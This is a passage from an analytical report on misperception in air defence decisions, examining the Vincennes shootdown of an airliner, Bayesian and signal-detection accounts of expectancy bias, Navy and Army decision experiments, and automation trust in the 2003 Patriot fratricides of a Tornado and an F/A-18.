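The tapes support part of the story. At 06:52 someone on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. It was a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet. Two men later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed F-14, though the airliner never exceeded 385. The operator who remembered a peak of 12,000 feet may have seen this aircraft's altitude. These matches are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but they are not three independent confirmations, because the ship's written report that afternoon gave the speed as 445 knots and may have influenced what people remembered.

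There are several difficulties:

- The operator's panel would also have shown that 4474 was 110 miles away and in a different direction.
- A single altitude does not reveal a descent. Even a jet losing 4,000 feet a minute would drop only about 330 feet in five seconds.
- The number disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so by 06:53:40 at the latest. That is about when the inquiry thought the captain first heard of a descent, and the crew recalled many of the lowest altitudes from after that.
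- The coordinator, who was the main source of the descent reports, remembered the track number changing while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. He had little reason to look up the old one.
- The exchange about 4474 depends on Rogers's memory, and nobody has identified the operator who answered him.

The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, but investigators had established only that two aircraft never held track number 4131 at the same time. Rogers's explanation concerns 4474, which two aircraft held one after the other, so it could be true even if the inquiry's finding is correct.

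The U.S. Naval Institute article raises a different objection. Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the airliner reached 20 miles, so a track that reappeared at 20 miles could not have prompted him. That is a fair reply to any claim that track 4474 first made him suspicious. But he held his fire at 20 miles, and a false report after that could still have affected his final decision.

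Dotterway's statistical argument is much weaker than the speed and altitude matches. She started with her eighteen recalled altitudes and removed two that fitted neither aircraft and seven that were close to the tapes. The correlation between altitude and time then went from −0.49 to −0.84, where −1 would be a perfectly straight descent. She took this as evidence that the crew had been seeing the A-6. But removing the memories of a climbing aircraft made the rest likely to describe a descent, whatever had caused the errors.

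In a later article, *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway describe the number mix-up only as "one possible explanation", but Cox, writing for the Navy's history office in 2018, tells it as fact. It is well established that the number was reused and that someone on the Vincennes looked at the wrong aircraft. Whether this produced the reports of descent is still an open question.

### A range mistaken for an altitude

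The US Department of Defense investigators also suggested a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his own panel. Aircraft altitudes are often spoken in thousands of feet, so "eleven, ten, nine" could mean either a decreasing range or a decreasing altitude.

If that happened, the false altitude should have fallen by 1,000 feet for every mile that the aircraft came closer, which is exactly the rate Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports. The coordinator last read the altitude correctly, at 11,000 feet, when the aircraft was 15 miles away, and from then on he updated the range whenever the circuit was free. He also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. His memory of exact ranges is doubtful, so this is not proof, but Fogarty's phrase "entirely possible" seems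 too cautious. At six miles a minute, the aircraft would have appeared to dive at 6,000 feet a minute, which would not have surprised anyone who thought they were watching a fighter.

The slip would not produce a speed of 445 knots, and it fits poorly with some men's recollection of a descent starting beyond 20 miles.

### Remembering the wreckage as the aircraft

One supervisor told the US Department of Defense inquiry that the missiles hit the aircraft when it was six miles away at 7,800 feet, an altitude the wreckage reached 33 seconds after the hit. Two other men remembered 7,000 feet, also at six miles. The missiles hit the airliner at eight miles, so these men had probably read their panels correctly as the wreckage fell, and later remembered the figures as belonging to an intact aircraft.

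The mistake may have entered the record very quickly. At 07:27, about half an hour after the shootdown, headquarters sent a message confirming the "kill" of an F-14 and giving its altitude and speed. The afternoon report was worded as a reconfirmation of 7,800 feet and descending, so the earlier message probably contained the same figure. Headquarters' messages did not mention a missing airliner until 14:45. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that operators invented a descent to excuse killing civilians. The U.S. Naval Institute article criticizes Fogarty for offering no opinion on that possibility.

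Altered memory explains the figures of 7,000 and 7,800 feet better than any of the other causes. It does not explain why Rogers and his air adviser both said they had heard before the launch that the aircraft was descending, unless they misremembered that too.

### Sensible reasoning from bad information

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions, has argued that the crew reasoned sensibly from bad information. A captain who hears that an F-14 is closing, descending and ignoring warnings can decide that it is attacking without being biased. On this view, another competent captain would probably have fired after hearing the same reports. The captain of the Sides is a weak test of this, because he had the F-14 label without the reports of a descent.

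Klein's argument is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it does not explain why a climbing aircraft was reported as descending. It is most convincing if the false altitude came from a wrong track number, because then the operator who reported that altitude was also reasoning well from what he saw. It is harder to apply to the air adviser, whose console showed the correct altitude.

Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake", but he doubted that it decided the outcome, partly because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles still had enough distance left to attack. He wrote in his review for the US Department of Defense that even without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude alone would not have saved the airliner, but this is a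 judgement about what Rogers would have done, and Crist was inclined to disagree.

### What an investigator should record

Everyone who judges the crew knows that the aircraft was an airliner, so any mistake that made it look like a fighter seems to have been caused by expectation. If a crew had made the same mistakes about a real F-14, probably nobody would have investigated. Scenario fulfilment is also hard to refute, because almost any false report of a threat can be taken as evidence for it.

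The larger obstacle is the lack of recordings from the internal voice circuits, without which investigators could not establish who first said "descending", or when, or what was on his panel at the time. With a complete record, they could have told the causes apart:

| Possible cause | What a complete record would contain |
|---|---|
| Expectation distorted the reading | The operator had the right track selected and its correct altitude displayed, but reported a lower one |
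| Wrong track number | The operator had another aircraft selected and reported its altitude correctly |
| Range taken for altitude | The "altitude" that someone reported matched the range at that moment |
| Repetition | The operator had not checked the altitude and spoke just after a colleague had reported it |
| Altered memory | Nobody mentioned the false altitude until after the missiles hit |

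To fill in such a table, a ship would need to record its internal circuits on the same clock as its sensor data. It would also need to log which track each person, including the captain and his advisers, had selected and what their panel displayed. If a machine labels a track or recommends firing on it, the log should include when the label or recommendation appeared and who had it on their screen.

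Interviewers should question witnesses separately, before the ship sends a written account that they can all absorb. They should ask whether a witness read or heard each altitude or code he recalls. Roberts recommends that investigators treat each inconsistency as a reason to collect more data, and that they keep the data separate from their interpretation. She also wants systems analysts and sociologists on the team alongside psychologists and military experts, because specialists tend to look for the problems their own discipline studies.

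An investigator might still find more than one cause. Suppose an operator types in the wrong track number, 4474, and reads 448 knots from his panel. He believes he is looking at an F-14 on its way to attack, so the speed seems about right. The panel also shows the aircraft 110 miles away, but he has no reason to doubt the track and does not look at the range. The wrong track number gives him a false speed, and his expectation keeps him from checking it.

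## Separating a reasonable expectation from a biased reading

An officer who has read a warning about fighters should be quicker to suspect a fighter than one who has not. The warning is evidence, and so is the knowledge that most aircraft from a particular airfield are airliners. If he ignored both and judged each track only by the numbers on his panel, he would mistake more airliners for fighters and more fighters for airliners. To show that a crew reasoned badly, an investigator therefore has to show that expecting an attack changed what they thought the panel showed, not just that they expected one.

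### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a track is hostile before a new clue arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the track is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the track is harmless. In an invented example, 20% of attackers would be climbing at a certain point and 80% descending, while 80% of airliners would be climbing and 20% descending. A climb then has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and a descent has a ratio of 4.

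An officer who starts with a 20% belief that the track is hostile has prior odds of 1 to 4. He sees a climb, multiplies those odds by 1/4, and gets 1 to 16, or about 6%. If he misreads the climb as a descent, he multiplies by 4 and gets even odds.

| Belief that the track is hostile, before | After a climb, read correctly | After the same climb, misread as a descent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 50% |
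| 60% | 27% | 86% |

An officer who starts at 60% and reads the climb correctly is still more than four times as suspicious as a colleague who started at 20%. He has done nothing wrong, because he had a warning that his colleague lacked and he lowered his suspicion when the evidence went against it.

The officer who ends at 86% has counted his expectation twice. He used it to set his starting odds, then it led him to misread a climb as a descent, which he treated as new evidence. The misreading makes his final odds 16 times higher than a correct reading would, whatever odds he started with. To reach 86% after reading the climb correctly, he would have needed to be 96% sure beforehand. An ordinary reading error would distort the odds just as much, but such errors should turn descents into climbs about as often as climbs into descents.

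A crew can also count evidence twice without misreading anything. An operator might report "probable fighter" partly because of the morning's intelligence warning. If the captain has already raised his own odds because of that warning and treats the operator's report as new evidence, he counts the warning twice. The same thing happens when people repeat each other. Three independent reports of a descent, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 64 and would raise a captain's probability estimate from 20% to 94%. If two of the three men are repeating the other, his estimate should rise only to 50%. Operators therefore have a good reason to report altitudes and leave the conclusions to somebody else.

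A captain who knows that his crew expects an attack should also give less weight to reports that fit that expectation. Suppose his operators misread half of all climbs as descents. They would then report a descent for 90% of attackers (the 80% that really are descending, and half of the other 20%) and for 60% of airliners. Such a report is much weaker evidence than a real descent. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so it should raise his estimate of the probability of an attack from 20% to 27%.

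None of this establishes what the prior should have been. Most of the aircraft that American ships challenged in the month before the loss of Flight 655 were Iranian military aircraft, but very few of those attacked anyone, and airliners used the same airfield. An officer could defend a high or a low prior from these facts, and the choice would affect his conclusion as much as most of the later clues. Choosing a bad prior is a mistake, but an officer who makes it may still have read his panel correctly.

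People sometimes put too much weight on what they already believe and sometimes too little. Martin Tolcott, a former head of psychological research at the US Office of Naval Research, reviewed the evidence in an invited paper in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992). The psychologist Ward Edwards showed in 1968 that people revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires in response to new evidence. Other experimenters found that people tend to ignore base rates (how common something is overall), which amounts to giving the prior too little weight. Telling crews to distrust their expectations could therefore make some crews' judgments worse.

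Tolcott also described American weather forecasters, who do this well. When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained very close to 70% of the time. But forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while an air defence officer may serve for years without learning whether an aircraft that turned away had meant to attack.

### A lower threshold or a poorer eye

After a warning, a crew will probably call more tracks hostile, including more airliners. They may have sensibly lowered their threshold for doing so, or they may have become worse at telling fighters from airliners. Signal detection theory measures each with a separate number.

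Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell a signal from noise. In the basic form of signal detection theory, the evidence from each kind of track follows a bell curve. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the observer is guessing. The response criterion, β, is the likelihood ratio at which the observer starts to say "hostile". An observer with a β below 1 says "hostile" more readily than one who favours neither answer.

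Both come from two rates that an experimenter can count: hits (hostile tracks that the operator calls hostile) and false alarms (harmless tracks that he calls hostile). *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, gives the formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

β = exp(−½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)] × d′)

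Here z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Three hypothetical operators each judge 100 attackers and 100 airliners, with the same proportions of climbs and descents as before. Anna has had no warning, reads her panel correctly, and calls a track hostile if it is descending. Ben has had a warning and reads his panel correctly, but he now calls some slow climbers hostile as well. Carl has had the same warning and uses Anna's rule, but he misreads half of the climbs as descents.

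| Operator | Hits | False alarms | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, no warning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Ben, lower threshold | 90% | 34% | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| Carl, misreads climbs | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 0.45 |

Ben and Carl catch the same number of attackers, and their criteria are almost equal. But Carl calls 26 more airliners hostile, and his d′ has dropped by more than a third. Someone who compared only their hits would miss this difference.

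Whether Ben has gone too far depends on the warning and on the stakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion follows from the probability of a signal and the ratio of costs to benefits. With P for the probability that a track is hostile, the standard formula is:

best β = (1 − P) / P × V

V is the stakes of judging a harmless track correctly divided by the stakes of judging a hostile one correctly. If the stakes are equal, V is 1, and the best β is 4 when 20% of tracks are hostile and 0.67 when 60% are. A captain who thinks shooting down an airliner is three times as bad as missing an attacker should triple both figures. He should still require only a sixth as much evidence after the warning as before it, because the prior odds have risen sixfold. The formula for the best β is Bayes' rule solved for the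 evidence that is just sufficient. Ben's criterion of 0.48 would be a little too low at 60% with equal stakes, and much too low if he cares more about airliners.

The method has a serious flaw, because it cannot always distinguish a misreading from a lowered threshold. If an expectation made every track look slightly more threatening by the same amount, hits and false alarms would rise together and d′ would stay the same, exactly as if the operator had lowered his threshold. The formulas would therefore group an operator who misreads every track with Ben.

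An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling half of the officers to expect fighters, showing both halves the same recorded tracks, and having each officer state the altitude and whether it is rising or falling before identifying the aircraft. The experimenter can then compare these reports with what the panel showed. If the officers told to expect fighters misread the panel no more often than the others but call more tracks hostile, the warning has changed their threshold. If they report more descents that did not occur, it has changed their reading, regardless of d′.

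Such an experiment needs many readings because trained officers seldom misread a number. An experimenter would need roughly 370 readings under each briefing to have a good chance of noticing that a warning had raised the rate of false descents from 2% to 6%, and more if a few officers supplied them all. Rates of zero are also a problem because z has no finite value there. The usual correction, which the hazard study used, replaces a rate of zero with half an error divided by the number of trials. An officer who made no false alarms on 20 airliners would be scored as if he had made them 2.5% of the time, so with few trials the correction affects the result considerably.

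### The same evidence in a different order

Researchers can look for biased judgement even when nobody knows the right answer, by varying the order in which officers see the same facts. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order, so a climb and a military code should lead an officer to the same conclusion whichever comes first. If officers who see the facts in different orders reach different conclusions, at least one group has misjudged something. Psychologists call this an order effect. It is a primacy effect if the early items have more influence and a recency effect if the late ones do.

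The experimenter has to be careful about which events to reorder, because their order can itself be evidence. An aircraft that descends before it receives a warning has behaved differently from one that descends afterward, so two officers shown these different sequences would be right to disagree.

The best-known experiments in air defence used officers of the US Army's Patriot missile system. The first was reported in Adelman and Bresnick's *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992). Their 1995 paper, *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, apparently describes the same experiment, which used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified aircraft differently. They also took different engagement actions, which matters more, because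 a change in questionnaire ratings alone might not have affected how they used their missiles.

The researchers were testing Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, which predicts such effects. It assumes that people adjust their current belief for each new item, and that contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Suppose each item moves the belief half of the remaining distance towards certainty, either for or against. An officer who starts at 50% goes up to 75% after a threatening clue and then down to 37.5% after a reassuring one. If the clues are reversed, he goes down to 25% and then up to 62.5%. The last clue has the larger effect in both orders, so the model predicts recency for a short run of conflicting items.

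In a simulator study that Adelman and colleagues published in 1996, however, early information had more influence on Patriot officers. Adelman et al. (1997), in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on Order Effects*, offered an explanation for the conflicting results. They tested experienced personnel, singly and in two-person teams, and found that some situations lead people to build an explanation of what the aircraft is doing. When a conflicting item arrives late, people try to fit it into that explanation. The early evidence has more influence if they succeed, and the late item does if they don't. There may also be no order effect.

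Suppose two officers at sea receive the same facts about an aircraft in a different order. The first sees it leave its air corridor and decides that it is a fighter. When he then receives a civil IFF code, he knows that military aircraft have sometimes answered in the shared mode, so he decides that the fighter is disguising itself and gets ready to fire. The second officer receives the civil code first and decides that the aircraft is an airliner. When it leaves the corridor, he supposes that the pilot is avoiding bad weather. Both explanations are plausible.

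Explaining away evidence can be reasonable. If attackers often imitate civil codes, an officer should treat a civil code as weak evidence. The mistake is to do so only when a hostile identification comes first. Working in teams may not prevent this, since Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* includes two-person teams among those who reinterpreted the same information. A second person who hears the evidence in the same order as the first may reach the same interpretation.

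The 1997 account implies that the Vincennes crew should have begun to doubt the F-14 identification if they had taken in the aircraft's steady climb to 13,000 feet. A civil code and radio silence are easy to explain away, but a steady climb is much harder to reconcile with an attack on a ship. Lieutenant Montford, who did notice the climb, suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. This fits the idea that the false altitude mattered, though one man's remark is weak evidence.

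Physicians show order effects as well. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), physicians estimated the probability that a patient had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, or had a brain tumour. They thought an ischaemic attack less probable if they learned of the patient's history of lung cancer at the end of the case instead of the beginning. Both more and less experienced physicians showed this recency effect. It also made no difference whether they gave one judgement at the end or a new one after each item, although the belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for a single final judgement. Neither experience nor asking people to update their estimates as they go is therefore a reliable safeguard.

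Stating a judgement may itself have an effect. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues study order effects together with what they call evaluation bias, which arises when people have to judge information instead of just observing it. Their subject is the law, but warship crews also have to state judgements, since they must label a track early, often on almost no evidence. An experiment on identification should therefore include a group that gives no label until the end.

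An order effect alone is not enough to identify which mental step went wrong. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) sort the explanations for primacy into four groups: biased search of memory, biased search of the surroundings, biased weighting of the information, and biased evaluation of it. More than one can operate at once. An officer who gives a climb too little weight will still report it correctly if asked, but one who evaluates it wrongly may call it a descent. Only biased evaluation is expectancy bias in the strict sense, and the Patriot results could come from either biased weighting or biased evaluation.

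### When everyone becomes more confident

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner's 1989 experiment comes closer to showing that a belief can change how people interpret new evidence. US Army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack in a simulated battle. Their early judgements differed, but after they all received the same further information, their confidence tended to rise whichever place they had chosen.

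It is hard to justify two analysts with opposing views both becoming more confident after reading the same report. Suppose one gives the north a 70% chance of being attacked and the other gives the south 70%. A report that is twice as likely if the attack is coming in the north should raise the first analyst to 82% and lower the second to 54%. If the second rises to 80% instead, he must be treating the report as evidence for the south. Reasonable people can occasionally move further apart on the same report because their background beliefs give it different meanings. But Tolcott, in his paper for Collyer, described an "overwhelming tendency" to see new information as confirmation, and it seems unlikely that so many analysts had background beliefs that justified reading it in their own favour.

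He concluded that the analysts had formed a model of the enemy's plan and distorted their assessment of later information to fit it. He called this confirmation bias, but in this report's terms it is closer to expectancy bias, because the analysts did not have to look for information. In a later experiment, analysts who could choose which items to learn about paid more attention to evidence against their view than those who passively received reports.

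This result is surprising because the usual fear is that people who choose their own evidence will choose whatever supports what they already believe. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, an exploratory study of epidemic response, cites research that found this tendency, but also research in which experts deliberately looked for information that would prove them wrong. Other people choose most of the reports that an officer on a warship receives. If Tolcott's result applies at sea, making him ask for the altitude might be better than having someone call it out.

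The analysts had more time than a ship's crew, and they were interpreting reports about a whole battlefield. A report of enemy units near a road leaves much more room for interpretation than an altitude on a panel. The experiment makes it credible that trained military people reinterpret ambiguous evidence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they will misread a plain number.

### The Navy's experiments after the Vincennes

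After the Stark and Vincennes incidents, researchers in the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme began by asking how officers normally decide what an aircraft is. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) analysed 14 real incidents involving the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was going on and 80 were about what to do.

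Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87% of the exchanges about the situation involved feature matching, in which officers compare events with ones they have met before. Another 12% (13% according to Hutchins and colleagues) involved story generation, in which officers construct a new explanation for what they see. The officers deliberated even less about actions, comparing several options in only about one case in twenty.

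Feature matching depends on expectation, much like the templates that Liebhaber and Feher inferred, because an officer who recognises a situation also remembers which cues to watch and what should happen next. The explaining away that Adelman et al. describe is part of story generation, which is much rarer, at 12%. Story generation may still matter disproportionately, since officers build stories when the facts seem to contradict each other, and they are most likely to shoot the wrong aircraft in those cases.

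The programme then put officers into a simulated combat information centre. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) describe pilot sessions in which ten teams worked through Persian Gulf scenarios while expert observers recorded 148 errors. The most common error was losing track of the overall situation, which happened 33 times, more than half of them in a single scenario. In 21 cases people did not act on what a teammate had told them, and in 15 they were slow to notice or respond to an important aircraft or ship. Teams failed to verify a reported track in only 6 cases and failed to use or pass on sensor information in only 5.

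The researchers observed that a captain who is unsure about an approaching aircraft can test his expectation by turning his own ship. If the aircraft turns to follow, its pilot is probably interested in the ship, and if it keeps to its original course, he probably is not. This test takes little effort and gives evidence with a large likelihood ratio, but only one of the teams tried it. A few teams illuminated the aircraft with fire-control radar, mostly as a step towards firing and not to see how the pilot would react.

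The main baseline experiment was smaller. Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of officers, with one officer in each pair playing the commanding officer and the other the tactical action officer. The four scenarios each lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest. The researchers counted only errors that might cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14 errors, with a range from 9 to 22, and the officers carried out only half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. Three naval experts agreed closely on how the error counts ranked.

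Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to defend the ship once an aircraft was within range to fire. Hutchins and colleagues blamed limited attention and memory for many of the errors. Officers wrongly engaged an aircraft twice, both times a Mirage fighter. The researchers scored these engagements as errors because the officers had skipped identification or warning, without claiming that the aircraft were harmless. The researchers' example of misperceived data is an aircraft reported as turning away when it was still approaching. That mistake makes a threat look safer, the reverse of what happened on the Vincennes.

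Morrison and colleagues list two further findings from the baseline tests that closely resemble what happened on the Vincennes. Some officers kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario regardless of new information. Others, when recalling tracks, confused climbing with descending or closing with opening.

The researchers classed the persistent first assessments as a decision bias, but they attributed the confusion about climbing and descending to the limits of short-term memory, along with mixed-up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033. That is a sensible default, because an officer who is following a dozen aircraft will forget things whether or not he expects an attack. To show that expectation was responsible, one would have to compare the number of slips that made a track look more dangerous with the number that made it look safer. If officers mistook climbs for descents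 three times as often as descents for climbs, forgetting alone would be a poor explanation.

Their other example of bias is less convincing. They include officers who assessed a track from information that was not about that track, such as old intelligence, similar aircraft or their own past experience. But priors come from such information, so an officer who uses last week's intelligence to set his starting odds is following Bayes' rule. He goes wrong if the intelligence is out of date, or if he relies on it instead of reading the altitude when he could. An observer cannot tell good use of background knowledge from bias without knowing what probability an officer started from and how much he changed it.

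### What the simulators left out

The TADMUS scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and had no definite ending. As in most real encounters, the simulated aircraft approached, perhaps to harass or to look, and then flew away. Hutchins and Kowalski point out that this made the scenarios realistic but left no right or wrong outcome to score. Because nobody decided whether the aircraft were hostile, an experimenter cannot count hits or false alarms for the calculations described above, or tell whether a suspicious crew was biased or merely cautious.

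Taking part in an experiment also creates an expectation. An officer in an air defence laboratory knows he is there to deal with possible threats. He will meet more suspicious aircraft in 25 minutes than he might in several quiet days at sea, so he is right to expect threats more than he would there. The rate at which he challenges or engages aircraft in the simulator is therefore a poor guide to the rate at sea. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between groups shown the same facts in different orders, are less affected because both groups know they are in a laboratory.

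The participants were also not in danger. Tolcott wrote that the programme would not try to simulate conditions that produce fear. Its researchers planned to use short decision times, heavy workload, ambiguous information, noise, competing voices and loss of sleep. He acknowledged that little was known about how stress affects thinking in combat, because combat stress is so difficult to reproduce. Fear might make people cling to their first idea, or it might make them check the altitude again. These experiments cannot show which, so designers have reason to be wary of anyone who quotes the experiments' error rates as though they came from combat.

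The baseline experiment had another limitation that matters for the Vincennes in particular. In the pilot sessions, the supporting operators varied so much that they affected how well the two senior officers did. To make the teams comparable in the baseline tests, the researchers filled the four supporting positions, including the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator, with naval personnel who were working for them. But on the Vincennes, the identification supervisor announced an F-14 and the tactical information coordinator reported a descent, so the experiment held constant the two jobs in which the most important misreadings seem to have occurred.

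## When the machine's recommendation creates the expectation

On the Vincennes, a sailor typed "F-14" beside a symbol on a large screen, and people who had not seen the evidence for that label began to treat the track as a fighter. In a more automated system, the computer attaches the label, often before anyone has looked at the track.

Suppose a system wrongly labels an airliner hostile. One reviewer read a warning that morning about an attack from the same direction. The label matches what he already expected, so he approves the engagement. Another reviewer has read no warning and has no view about the track until she sees the label, which leads her to expect an attack and approve the engagement too. Their approvals would look the same in a log, but the reviewers need different help. Hiding the label until she had judged the track herself might have prevented her error, but he would probably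 have made the same error anyway because his expectation came from the warning.

A trusted label also affects what a reviewer checks next. In the studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarised, an officer's first hypothesis determined which cues he checked, and a label supplies that hypothesis. If the label is "ballistic missile", the reviewer looks up where the track will land and how many seconds remain, and doesn't consult the airline timetable or try to call the pilot. His checks are sensible if the label is right, but they can't show that it is wrong, because a computer can also project an impact point for an aircraft. The evidence he collects therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so he will feel better informed but have almost no better grounds for firing.

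### The Tornado

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both times, its operators believed the target was a missile.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two operating modes. Operators must approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system engages unless they veto it. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles.

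Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on the ground were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on a radar's transmissions, so the crew had reason to think they were its target. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The track was the Tornado, and their missile killed both men aboard instantly.

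The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began to descend. The training of the crew who checked the computer's classifications also concentrated on generic threats and neglected both the Iraqi threat and false alarms.

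The IFF query was also a weaker check than it seemed, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for labelling the track a missile. When the battery crew noted that the track had not answered, they were repeating that test. The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not have read a reply in Mode 1, the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft were using, because nobody had loaded the codes. Loading them would not have helped if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder.

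The battery was operating largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and the board criticised those rules for allowing this to happen.

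US Central Command's account, in *War.gov*'s *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF transponder and finds no negligence by the crew. The British board agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it counted the fault as one of eight contributory factors. The fault left the aircraft unidentified, and the system's broad criteria then led it to classify the aircraft as a missile.

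The Tornado case doesn't fit the definition of automation bias very well, though people often cite it as an example. The operators had little evidence that contradicted the machine. They lacked the wider air picture, and their one check agreed with the computer for a bad reason. More sceptical operators might have waited a few seconds longer, which might well have been enough to prevent the mistake. But telling operators to look at contrary evidence doesn't help when they haven't been given any.

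### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not engage anything until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The order to ready a launcher, which sounded like preparation, therefore became the final approval to fire.

On 2 April 2003 the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.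 The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), White's aircraft was one of two flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile. The battery notified the command centre, which designated the aircraft's path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

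These accounts disagree about whether the operators were looking at the jet or a false track, and about whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, also write that the system misclassified the aircraft, so Hawley's later account differs from his earlier one. The Central Command summary did not explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. The interference explanation addresses this, because if the operators were looking at a false track, they did not make that mistake. But Hawley gives no source for the director's intention, and Central Command's full report is not public, so the disagreement remains unsettled.

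Either way, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed to the people involved, because two radars of the same design, running similar software in the same area, can make the same mistake for the same reason.

Crews also had reason to doubt the computer. In *Blue On Blue*, a report for CBS 11 News in Texas, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. Riggs had been with a Patriot battery during the war, and an article in the AI Incident Database quotes his report that operators were seeing spurious tracks identified as incoming ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were real. Some operators therefore knew that the computer could be wrong, but knowing this is little help in deciding whether a particular track is real.

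### What Patriot crews learned to trust

The Army trained these crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that operators had learned to trust the software and that the operating protocol was largely automatic. Hawley and Mares quote Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, on crews' "absolute trust in automation". An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement.

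Hawley has the strongest view, but he is not a neutral witness. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against Patriot's automatic mode, and he recalls an Army investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything. People tend to remember warnings that came true. But British investigators and the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion about trust, so the conclusion does not depend on his memory.

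Trust in the Patriot system had some basis. Crews engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable one. That record shows the system was good at hitting missiles, but it is very little evidence of how often the system would mistake something else for a missile, which is what the reviewer needed to know. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that produced those nine engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The board pointed out that with some 60 Patriot units operating, even a very improbable failure could be expected to happen somewhere.

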